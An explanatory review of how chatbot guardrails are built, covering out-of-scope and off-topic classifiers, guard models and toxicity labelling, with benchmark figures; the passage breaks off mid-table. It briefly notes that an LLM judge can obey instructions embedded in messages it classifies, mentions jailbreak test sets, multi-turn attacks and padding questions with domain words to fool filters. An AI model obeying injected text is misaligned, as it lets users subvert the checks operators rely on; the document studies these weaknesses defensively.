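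A trained classifier is also tied to its domain. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, split 150 kinds of request between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for the first app correctly identified 96.8% of that app's requests and 0% of the other's. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, got about 94% right for each app when given only a list of that app's labels. The test's design guaranteed the 0%, since the RoBERTa model could only output the first app's labels, but a company that builds chatbots for many clients would face the same problem with each new client.

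### Out-of-scope intent detection

The requests in that experiment came from research on an older problem, detecting out-of-scope messages. Before chatbots could write freely, many matched each message to one of a fixed list of requests, called intents, such as "check balance" or "report lost card". A message that matched none of them was out of scope.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, published the collection, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope messages. The researchers tried three ways of detecting the latter:

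- treating "out of scope" as a 151st intent, with its own training examples
- calling a message out of scope if the classifier's confidence in its best guess was below a threshold
- running a separate in-or-out classifier first

None of these worked well. BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, identified about 97% of in-scope messages correctly, but it caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope messages when they had their own label and 52.3% with a confidence threshold. Increasing the out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised the share caught using the label from 40.3% to 59.2%, and no system caught more than 66%. Even with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added to the out-of-scope examples for the separate classifier, BERT caught only 40.4%, so random text seems to be a poor substitute for things users might ask.

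Realistic off-topic examples are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write out-of-scope messages, only about 69% were out of scope. The rest matched one of the 150 in-scope intents, and someone who knew the whole list had to find them.

Most of the out-of-scope messages in CLINC150 are also far from any one domain. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them and found four related to banking. They made a harder test by removing five banking intents, such as freezing an account, from the chatbot's supported list. With five training examples for each remaining intent, RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the distant messages but only 78.4% of the unsupported banking requests. Its precision fell from 92.9% to 78.6%.

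Most of the confusions remained after the researchers masked the words that the confused intents had in common, so shared words did not fully explain them. The classifier still assigned one message, reduced to "my water" and a blank, to the intent for checking a bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84.

Rodrigues and Vas repeated the CLINC150 test with recent tools. The precision figures in this table were calculated from the recall and F1 they reported.

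| Classifier | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision | In-scope messages given the right intent | Median time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 36.4% | 89% | 90.7% | Under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 58.1% | 98% | 96.0% | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples | 85.6% | 84% | 89.2% | 981 ms |

Claude caught many more out-of-scope messages than RoBERTa, but it also wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope messages, compared with roughly 0.2% for RoBERTa. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude is far better at recognising what is out of scope, but part of the gap comes from how readily each model rejects messages. RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope messages if it had been adjusted to reject as many in-scope ones as Claude did.

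The older research's methods still apply, as does its main finding that unsupported requests within the subject are much harder to detect than unrelated ones. Its emphasis on recall is less applicable to modern chatbots. Larson and colleagues cared most about recall because a missed message made the chatbot do something completely wrong, while a user who was mistakenly refused could try again. A modern chatbot that misses an off-topic message may just answer an unrelated request, such as one for a limerick, so false positives can be the worse error. Its domain is also usually described in a paragraph of prose, and users will ask legitimate questions that nobody listed in advance.

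### Classifying pairs of system prompt and message

Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, wanted a classifier that would work for a new chatbot before it had any users. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, made the domain an input. Their classifier is a function of the system prompt S and the user's message U:

F(S, U) = 1 if U is off-topic for S, and 0 if it is on-topic

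If such a function works for system prompts it has not seen, a client only has to supply its own system prompt. According to GovTech's *Off-Topic Classification Model*, the documentation for one of the two published models, a developer submits pairs of system prompts and messages and gets a prediction for each pair.

Training such a model takes examples from many domains. GovTech had none, so the team generated them with GPT-4o. Each time, GPT-4o wrote a system prompt, along with some messages that fit it and some that did not. To get variety, the team changed the prompt lengths, supplied random seed words, and rotated the real system prompts shown as examples. They aimed for tasks that organisations use language models for, such as writing reports and answering questions about documents. This produced more than 2 million prompt-message pairs, and the main test used 17,201 of them that were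 held back from training.

The team fine-tuned two kinds of model on this data. One is a bi-encoder, which processes the system prompt and the user's message separately and then compares the results. A basic bi-encoder computes the system prompt's embedding once and reuses it for every message, which reduces computation. However, a single embedding may lose details such as "questions about medicines are allowed, but not about side effects".

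GovTech's version is more elaborate. It runs each text through a small embedding model with 33 million parameters, then through an extra layer trained for that kind of input. Cross-attention layers then let each text affect how the model represents the other. The model reduces each text to one vector only after this step, then joins the two vectors and classifies the result.

A cross-encoder joins the system prompt and the message into one text before processing them, so every word of the message can affect how the model represents every word of the prompt. This should help with exceptions and fine distinctions, but the system has to process the whole prompt again for each message. For its cross-encoder, GovTech fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that others had trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This model accepts much shorter inputs than the bi-encoder, so long system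 prompts like BankHelper's may not fit. GovTech limited the bi-encoder to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), although its underlying model can take 8,192.

On an NVIDIA T4, an older graphics card, the bi-encoder processed 2,216 pairs a minute and the cross-encoder 1,919, or about 0.03 seconds per pair for each. Because the bi-encoder was only about 15% faster, a GovTech developer would choose between them mainly on accuracy and prompt length.

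### Asking a language model to judge

The most expensive design uses a general-purpose language model to classify a message as related or unrelated to the system prompt. If the classification prompt includes no examples, this is zero-shot classification. It needs no training data, and a client can redefine its domain by editing a sentence.

The instructions can ask for more than a yes or no. Lei and colleagues wrote a prompt that sorts questions into in-domain, related but outside the domain, and unrelated, and gives each a score from 1 to 5. In one worked example, a chatbot about children's nutrition is asked which blood-sugar reading confirms diabetes in adults, and the expected label is "related but outside", with a score of 3. The judge must also state whether a distant link to the domain is possible. It makes sense to ask this separately, because a language model can find some connection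 between health policy and almost anything.

In Rodrigues and Vas's test, Claude Haiku cost about $0.25 per 1,000 messages and took roughly 400 times as long as RoBERTa. Haiku took longer than 1.8 seconds on one message in twenty. A language model judge can also follow instructions in the message it is supposed to classify, and its accuracy depends on how the client describes the domain. In controlled experiments, *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that the number of intents and how broadly they were defined greatly affected language models' ability to detect out-of-scope messages.

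To save time, the system can run a small classifier on every message and send only the uncertain ones to the language model. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* reports that such a hybrid came within 2% of the language model's accuracy with half the delay. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid built for a chatbot that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. If a message is unlike the training data, Llama 3.1 8B classifies it as one of the small classifier's three most likely intents or as "out of scope".

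The team fine-tuned Llama to detect out-of-scope messages without collecting any. They paired each ordinary request with three wrong intents and made "out of scope" the correct answer. When Llama judged every message in a set from real users, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the messages it labelled out of scope were in scope. Sending every message to Llama gave no better overall F1 than sending a moderate share (0.850 against 0.857).

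### The Singapore results

Chua and colleagues compared their two classifiers with most of the cheaper designs, GPT-4o mini as a zero-shot judge, and a chatbot instructed to ignore irrelevant messages. They also tried ColBERT, a search model that compares two texts word by word. These are the results on the 17,201 generated pairs.

| Approach | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
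| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini as zero-shot judge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o told to ignore irrelevant messages | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini told the same | – | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ColBERT, not fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
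| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

(The F1 of 0.91 for the instructed GPT-4o mini doesn't match its precision and recall, which give 0.88.)

Cosine similarity missed 58% of off-topic messages despite a ROC-AUC of 0.89. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores rank messages across all thresholds, while recall depends on the threshold in use. With a precision of 0.97, that threshold was evidently set to flag only the clearest cases. Flagging more messages would have caught more off-topic ones but also produced more false positives, so the F1 of 0.59 understates what the method can do.

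The two cross-encoder rows show how much the generated data contributed. Before fine-tuning, the model could judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, but barely half of the messages it flagged were off-topic. A question about hearing aids is relevant to a system prompt about health policy, even though the two don't mean the same thing.

The cross-encoder scores 0.99 against 0.97 for GPT-4o mini as a zero-shot judge, and this small difference comes entirely from false positives. If half of the test pairs were off-topic, the rounded figures imply that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about 5% of on-topic messages and the cross-encoder about 1%. In live traffic with 10% off-topic messages, roughly a third of GPT-4o mini's blocks would then be mistakes, against about 8% of the cross-encoder's. That would be a good reason to train a classifier, provided the cross-encoder did as well on real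 messages as on generated ones.

### How well the Singapore results hold up

GPT-4o generated both the training and test data, writing the on-topic and off-topic messages for each system prompt together. A classifier can therefore do well on the test by learning how GPT-4o writes off-topic messages when prompted to. In the paper's example, a travel assistant is asked to debug Python code, which has almost nothing to do with travel.

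The researchers recognised the risk and tested the classifiers on pairs from other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers still scored 0.99 on every measure. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. The paper lists the bi-encoder's F1 on the Llama pairs as 0.99, but its precision and recall give 0.93. These results suggest that the classifiers don't depend heavily on GPT-4o's style, but every pair came from a language model rather than a user.

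Chua and colleagues also argue that their classifiers generalise to harmful messages and jailbreaks. They paired each harmful prompt from other collections with a random system prompt from their own data, reasoning that a harmful prompt would be off-topic for any reasonable business chatbot.

| Source of harmful prompts | Recall, cross-encoder | Recall, bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
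| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| GovTech's own Singapore-specific set | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |

A harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt would nearly always be off-topic too, so the classifiers may have flagged the harmful prompts only for being off-topic. The first three collections contain no harmless prompts to check this against, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would have had a recall of 1.

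JailbreakBench includes harmless prompts, and the paper reports a ROC-AUC of 0.92 for the bi-encoder and 0.80 for the cross-encoder. To calculate these, the team must have labelled the harmless prompts on-topic, but the paper doesn't say which system prompts it paired them with. If the team chose system prompts at random, most of those labels contradict the paper's own definition, and a perfect topic-relevance classifier would have flagged almost everything and scored about 0.5. A score of 0.92 would then mean that the bi-encoder was detecting harmfulness as well as relevance. If the team chose system prompts that matched the harmless prompts, the test was fair, and the result is good but well short of 0.99.

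The recall figures are more useful as a test of topic relevance on unfamiliar text. All of these harmful prompts were off-topic for their system prompts, and the cross-encoder missed 17–32% of them, compared with 1% of the off-topic messages GPT-4o generated. Although it beat the other model on generated data, it did worse on all four outside collections, so a client comparing the two from the main table alone could easily pick the wrong one.

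GovTech has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024, but the paper reports no results from live traffic. The researchers planned to add real messages to the training data after launch. GovTech's public list of models shows no update to either classifier after November 2024, although the agency published new versions of its toxicity classifier in November 2025. GovTech may have updated the off-topic classifiers internally.

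Harder generated data could make such tests more informative. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, specifies four levels of off-topic request, from those that seem reasonable and are in the chatbot's domain but exceed its duties, to those unrelated to the domain. A classifier's recall at the first level would be a much better guide to how it will perform with a ministry's users than its average recall over all four.

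### Messages that are hard to label

"Hello" has no topic, so under a strict reading of Chua and colleagues' definition it is off-topic for every system prompt. But a chatbot that refuses to answer a greeting looks broken. Their classifiers also performed slightly worse on short messages, which contain less information. CLINC150 has one group of intents for small talk and another for requests about the assistant itself, such as changing its language. A client can also account for such messages by adding greetings, thanks and complaints to the in-domain training examples, or by letting them through with a fixed rule.

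Mixed requests, which no single label fits, cause a different problem for classifiers that use embeddings. The embedding of "Does the scheme cover hearing aids, and can you write my mother a birthday poem?" falls somewhere between the two subjects. Rzepka and colleagues exploited the same weakness by adding domain vocabulary to an unrelated question. The system could score each sentence separately and tell the chatbot which parts to decline, but a sentence is often unclear without the rest of the message.

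Every classifier design works less well when the chatbot's domain is broad. Chua and colleagues advise defining a closed task in the system prompt, because it is nearly impossible to judge whether a message is relevant to a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant for citizens." A client whose chatbot must cover a broad domain may do better to list what it must not discuss.

GovTech's training data was mainly in English, and the team warns that its models may do worse in other languages. With a multilingual embedding model, a classifier trained in one language can work in another, because a sentence and its translation should get similar embeddings. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic questions into English and sent them to their Japanese-trained filters. With the stronger multilingual models, the filters still refused questions, but results varied a lot between models. The test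 again had no legitimate questions, so a filter that treated all English text as off-topic would have looked excellent. A client should first test each language with legitimate questions.

### Classifying a conversation

Many messages make sense only in context. After an answer about hearing aids, "And for my mother?" is in-domain, but the classifiers described so far would score that message alone. Adding earlier turns to the input solves this, but the longer input is slower to process and may exceed the model's limit. The earlier turns can also outweigh the latest message, so that a request for a Python script passes as on-topic because it follows ten turns about hearing aids. The training examples should therefore be conversations, labelled by whether the latest message is on-topic given what came before, like the ones that Sreedhar and colleagues generated to fine-tune their chatbot.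 Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the follow-up as a complete question ("Does the scheme cover hearing aids for my mother?"), which an ordinary classifier can then score.

A classifier that reads the conversation can also judge the user's intent. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that encourages smokers to think about quitting, and tested it with 106 smokers. GPT-4o monitored each conversation and output "True" if the smoker was deliberately leading the chatbot off track. Under its instructions, demanding an outlandish response is an example of this, but disagreeing with the counsellor or saying goodbye does not by itself count. The model was also told to give the smoker the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases.

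This question is narrower than topic relevance and suits counselling better, because someone may need to talk about a divorce before getting to cigarettes. The researchers used the labels to exclude participants who weren't taking part seriously, and suggested that a deployed system could use such labels to end a conversation.

Ali and colleagues used a second GPT-4o check to find counsellor replies that might encourage smoking or self-harm. They accepted many false positives from this check because the system wrote another reply whenever one was flagged, and it never needed more than four attempts to produce an acceptable one. They tolerated fewer false positives from the off-track classifier because those could cut off a smoker who wanted help.

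Other researchers have tried to measure how far a conversation has moved. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, were looking for conversations that become dangerous through a series of harmless-looking steps, which is a different problem from going off-topic. One of their signals would apply to both, though. It compares an embedding of the user's stated aim at the start, e₀, with an embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t:

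drift(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t)

The researchers call drift a weak indicator and don't use it alone to trigger any action. They combined it with measures of how much sensitive information the chatbot had revealed and whether it was refusing less often. With fixed weights, the combination had a ROC-AUC of only about 0.60. When they searched for better weights on a larger set of conversations, drift had a weight of zero in the best combination, although two of the five attack types in that set were designed to keep drift low.

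To judge topic relevance, the system should compare each turn with the client's domain and use earlier turns only to work out what the user means. Distance from the opening message is the wrong measure because it could flag a ministry's user who moves from hearing aids to dental bills, both of which are within the domain, and miss one who opens with a request for a poem and sticks to it.

A small neural network did much better than fixed weights. It processed the same signals turn by turn, along with others such as the length of each reply. After training only on generated conversations, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations with human-written messages. On the same conversations, two ready-made guard models, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B, scored 0.695 and 0.997 respectively. The dangerous and ordinary conversations came from different collections, so differences in style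 may have helped all three models tell them apart.

Mishra and colleagues found a worse flaw in CoSafe, an older test set. Every conversation labelled a gradual attack had three user messages and every one labelled a direct attack had one, so a program could have told them apart perfectly just by counting messages. Anyone who creates off-topic conversations by inserting extra turns into normal ones could make the same mistake.

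## How is a toxicity classifier built?

A toxicity classifier can have much the same structure as a topic-relevance classifier, but its labels are harder to get. A health ministry can simply decide whether dental bills are in its chatbot's domain, but not what counts as abusive. Developers therefore ask people, who often disagree, to judge examples, and train the classifier to reproduce their judgements.

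### From votes to a training target

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and asked three native speakers of each dialect whether each comment was sexist. The guidelines defined sexist comments as those that degrade or stereotype women, treat them unfairly or excuse harming them. They also listed kinds of comments that mention women without being sexist, including a woman's own account of mistreatment.

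The annotators were careful, correctly labeling an average of 98.3% of hidden test comments with obvious answers. Yet they split two to one on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33% of comments sexist and another labeled 55%, so the two probably had different thresholds for sexism.

The developer has to turn such votes into a target y for training. If two of three annotators call a comment toxic, there are three common choices:

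- **Hard label.** The majority wins, so y = 1.
- **Soft label.** The target is the share of votes, so y = 0.67.
- **One label per annotator.** The classifier has a separate output for each annotator and learns to predict each vote.

For the first two, training adjusts the classifier so that its score p makes this quantity small:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals the label, so a hard label of 1 pushes p toward 1 and a soft label of 0.67 pushes it toward 0.67. Training on the soft label therefore does not push the classifier to be more certain than the annotators were.

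For the Arabic comments, the choice between hard and soft labels made little difference to how often a classifier matched the majority. Soft labels brought scores closer to the annotators' split on contested comments but further from it on unanimous ones. No method reliably identified the comments people would disagree about, so a client can't rely on middling scores to find messages that need human judgement. The classifiers trained on hard labels, and a large language model, were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments but only 9–23% of unanimous ones.

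According to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), researchers used to treat disagreement between annotators as noise to remove and increasingly treat it as information. Some developers still use labelling methods that hide it. For one recent NVIDIA model, a single person labelled each human-annotated example, and reviewers checked the work. In *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), three language models labelled Singaporean forum posts, and the binary classifier was trained only on the 72% of posts on which all three agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves the other 28% of posts out of training.

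### Dialect and community

Annotators need to know how the client's users talk. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. After that, they also required annotators to be nationals born there. Foo and Khoo give the example of "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The word comes from the initials of a trade agreement, so a classifier trained on American comments would probably not flag it as abuse.

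Classifiers can also wrongly flag a slur that members of a community use among themselves. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. No system's verdicts reliably matched the annotators', and all the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. However, three of the systems could only report whether a text was harmful, and the researchers counted that as a verdict on the slur, which may explain some of the disagreement.

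### Rude wording and harmful requests

Two invented messages to the ministry's chatbot show that "toxic" can mean quite different things:

- "Where's my bloody refund, you useless clowns?"
- "Could you kindly advise how I might keep claiming for my late father without the scheme noticing?"

A classifier trained to find abusive comments should score the first message high and the second low. A classifier trained on harm categories for chatbots may do the reverse, because the second message is a request for help with fraud. A topic-relevance classifier would probably also pass the second message, because it is about the scheme.

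Foo and Khoo compared the categories that widely used systems covered in 2024. Perspective API, a service for moderating online comments that is now closing, had categories for toxicity and profanity but none for self-harm. OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard covered self-harm but had no category for text that was merely rude. Some newer lists cover both. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 24 default categories for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, including profanity, harassment, fraud, malware and "unauthorized advice". A company that turned on all of them would block messages from angry customers who swear, and might also block its own chatbot's explanation of a medical benefit.

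### An encoder with a classification head

An encoder is a language model that converts a text into numbers instead of writing a continuation. To make one into a toxicity classifier, a developer adds a small final layer, called a head. The classifier then works in three steps:

1. It splits the message into tokens.
2. The encoder computes a vector h for the whole message. The words before and after each token both affect that token's contribution.
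3. The head computes σ(w · h + b), the same formula as for a logistic topic-relevance classifier, and the result is the score.

Training on labelled comments adjusts both the head and the encoder. A classifier that detects several kinds of harm can have several heads on one encoder.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained AraBERT, an Arabic encoder, on about 4,600 comments to label text as sexist or non-sexist. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 0.799 when the prompt contained the annotators' definition and 24 examples.

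The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra scored similarly but tended to make opposite kinds of error. Across the test sets, the encoders missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11% but flagged harmless comments more often. The researchers examined 89 false positives that the encoders avoided. Of these, 35 were religious advice on matters such as women's dress, including 23 that all three annotators called not sexist. It therefore helps a client comparing two classifiers to read a sample of each one's mistakes as well as its F1.

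Encoders can also be trained on examples of chatbot use instead of comments. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 such examples, all labelled. Its three heads predict whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied and whether the answer is harmful. Its average F1 on public tests of these tasks was 0.829, slightly higher than that of two larger models that write out their reasoning.

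### A hosted moderation service

With a hosted service, the client sends each text to a provider and gets back a score for each category. A message might get 0.62 for harassment, 0.04 for hate and 0.01 for self-harm. The client compares each score with the threshold it has set for that category to decide what to do.

The model behind the service may resemble the encoder design. Foo and Khoo describe an earlier version of OpenAI's service as a small language model with a separate head for each toxicity category. The client doesn't have to train or run a model, but it has to send its users' messages to another company. The client can raise the threshold for harassment but can't change the provider's definition of harassment, and a model update could shift the scores that the client's thresholds depend on.

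*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial services with five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They blocked too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech (replies that challenge abuse), but missed hate expressed in coded language.

A hosted service's low F1 may be partly due to its threshold. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tests classifiers on prompts that annotators wrote in Southeast Asian languages. Averaged over the languages, Microsoft's Azure service had an F1 of only 0.279, but a ROC-AUC of 0.831 and a false positive rate of 0.2%. It ranked the prompts fairly well but flagged very few, so a lower threshold would have caught more harmful ones. The paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard model still ranked the prompts much better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.989.

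### A guard model

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to detect harmful text. Its input contains a policy that defines the categories of harm, the user's message, and sometimes the chatbot's answer. It outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the categories violated.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score before it produces one, and a system can use these raw scores to calculate an adjustable score for the text. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates the policy. If the raw scores for these words are z_yes and z_no, then

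score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

With raw scores of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82. A client that receives only the word "Yes" or "No" can't adjust the threshold.

Training rewards a guard model only for producing the right verdict, which it can often do by relying on a few telling words. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the phrase "credit card details" can largely determine the verdict even when the card belongs to a fictional character, and that moving the phrase within the message can reverse the verdict. Such models also tend to be overconfident.

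The researchers' alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text x and measures how well the model can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

s = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

LLaDA-Guard labels the text "unsafe" if s is above zero. Every word of the text now affects training. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts containing alarming words, but it takes more computation than predicting one word because it has to reconstruct the text repeatedly under both assumptions.

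The main advantage of a guard model is that a client can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. It is less certain how closely the model will follow the new wording. Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to their prompts and found that the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

### LionGuard and local language

GovTech, the Singapore agency behind the off-topic classifiers, also develops a toxicity classifier called LionGuard. Foo and Khoo built the first version because existing systems had not been tested rigorously on Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects.

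*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the classifier, which sends each text to an OpenAI embedding model that returns 3,072 numbers. A small network with 0.85 million parameters turns these numbers into scores. One head estimates whether the text is safe overall, and six others cover categories such as hate. Each category head gives the probability p₁ that the text reaches at least the milder level of harm and the probability p₂ that it reaches the severe level, with p₂ never larger than p₁. For hateful content, the milder level is a discriminatory statement and the severe level is hate speech.

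To label the training data cheaply, the team had six people and six language models label the same examples, then used the three models that agreed best with the people to label the rest. The final training set had only 26,207 texts. Classifiers trained on Singaporean comments alone had an average F1 of 0.803, compared with 0.453 for public English datasets alone and 0.815 for both together. Adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil made the results worse, possibly because translation removed some of the toxicity.

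On RabakBench, a set of local test messages, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 0.881 in Singlish. The best of the four hosted services tested scored 0.696, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.606. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 0.666, behind Google's service (0.734) and Llama Guard 4 (0.730). GovTech built both LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and the researchers mapped every system's output to LionGuard's categories, so some of the advantage may come from the classifier and the benchmark using similar definitions of unsafe content. On a general English test from OpenAI, LionGuard 2 scored 0.705 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.822.

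Two successors use the same approach with different embeddings. According to GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* demonstration page, version 2.1 uses Google's Gemini embeddings, while 2-lite uses a 300-million-parameter embedding model that a client can run itself. Running the model itself matters to a public body that can't send citizens' messages to an outside company. GovTech's *LionGuard 2* model collection, which lists both as updated in November 2025, gives 849,000 parameters for the 2.1 classifier and 259,000 for the lite one. The scores above don't apply to either version. When Tan and colleagues swapped in other embedding models, F1 in Singlish fell to between 0.446 and 0.642.

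### Size, speed and adaptability

| Design | Example | Size | Reported speed | How a client changes what it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with heads | LeanGuard | 395 million parameters | One pass, about 1/100 of the computation of a small reasoning model | Retrain it |
| Embedding with heads | LionGuard 2 | 0.85 million, plus the embedding model | About 0.15 seconds for a 40-token message on one CPU | Retrain the heads in under two minutes |
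| Hosted service | OpenAI's omni-moderation | Provider runs it | Depends on the network and provider | Change the threshold for each category |
| Guard model | Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | About 0.03 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 | Rewrite the policy |

The speeds were measured on different hardware and inputs, so they show only that any of these designs can be fast enough for a chat. An H100 is an expensive data-centre processor, and a 4-billion-parameter model may run much slower without one.

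Fine-tuning a large model for one purpose sometimes gains little over training a small one. In an early test on Singlish, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning took 16 hours on a data-centre processor, and the model reached an F1 of 0.898 on RabakBench. The small heads took 60 seconds to train on a CPU and reached 0.858. A client that expects to revise its labels every week may prefer the small heads because they are faster to retrain.

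### Guard models that reason first

Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which adds a large delay. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) timed three models with 8 billion parameters on one H100.

| Model | Method | Seconds per query | Tokens produced | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Immediate verdict | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.756 |
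| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning | 4.41 | 289.4 | 0.838 |
| CoLaGuard | Internal reasoning | 0.34 | 12.9 | 0.838 |

CoLaGuard, the researchers' own model, first learns to write out its reasoning. Training then gradually replaces the written steps with internal ones, in which the model's activations become its next input instead of a word. At run time it takes six internal steps.

Much of GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard's lead of about eight F1 points may come from their training data rather than from reasoning, because both trained on data from the same collections as five of the ten test sets. CoLaGuard still scored 0.809 with its internal reasoning steps switched off, well above Llama Guard 3.

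Na trained two versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples, one to write reasoning before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Both had an F1 score of 0.814. When Na had a reasoning guard model regenerate its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. So the written reasoning usually justified a conclusion the model would have reached anyway.

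Reasoning also made the scores less useful for setting a threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while the reasoning model caught 10.1% because its scores were bunched near 0 and 1.

Na suggests that reasoning might help with policies that take several steps to apply. NVIDIA's results on custom policies are mixed. Turning on reasoning raised Nemotron 3.5's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a test scenario about games but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about film. Singh and colleagues recommend immediate verdicts where speed matters and reasoning for audits and policy review. The guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026) predicts how difficult each decision is and writes reasoning only for the hard ones.

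A ministry could block messages with a fast classifier, then run a reasoning model on the blocked messages overnight and give staff its explanations to check. It would have little reason to make every user wait four seconds for the reasoning model.

### Checking the message, the answer or both

An input check can block a message before the chatbot processes it. An output check comes later and may delay the answer. If the system holds back the whole answer until the check is complete, the user can't read the text as the chatbot produces it.

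Some classifiers check the answer as it appears. HaloGuard 2.0 gives every token a probability of being unsafe, so the system can cut the answer off partway, though the user may still see the first few words of something offensive. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that the check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token on an H100 handling 64 answers at once, or about 0.07 seconds over a 200-token answer.

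A domain-restricted chatbot usually needs different toxicity rules for user input and for its own output. The input check should tolerate profanity from angry customers but react to content such as threats against staff. The output check can be much stricter and still rarely block a good answer, because the chatbot has no reason to swear or insult anyone. If it does block one, the system can generate another, as Ali and colleagues' counselling chatbot did.

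The output classifier needs the user's message for context, but that message can also cause it to misjudge the reply. If a customer writes a string of insults and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry about the delay. Could you give me your claim number?", the classifier could react to the insults and block a good reply. Lek and colleagues list this kind of leakage from the user's prompt among the weaknesses of existing guard models. A client can test for it by pairing abusive messages with polite answers.

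### A complaint that quotes abuse

Suppose a user writes to the ministry's chatbot:

"Your adviser called me a stupid old cow when I asked about my hearing aid. How do I make a complaint?"

The input check uses an encoder trained on online comments, with a threshold of 0.70. It gives this message a score of 0.88, so the chatbot sends the user a fixed reply asking her to be respectful, even though it was the adviser who insulted her. (The scores are invented.)

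To find the cause, an engineer changes one part of the message at a time:

| Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
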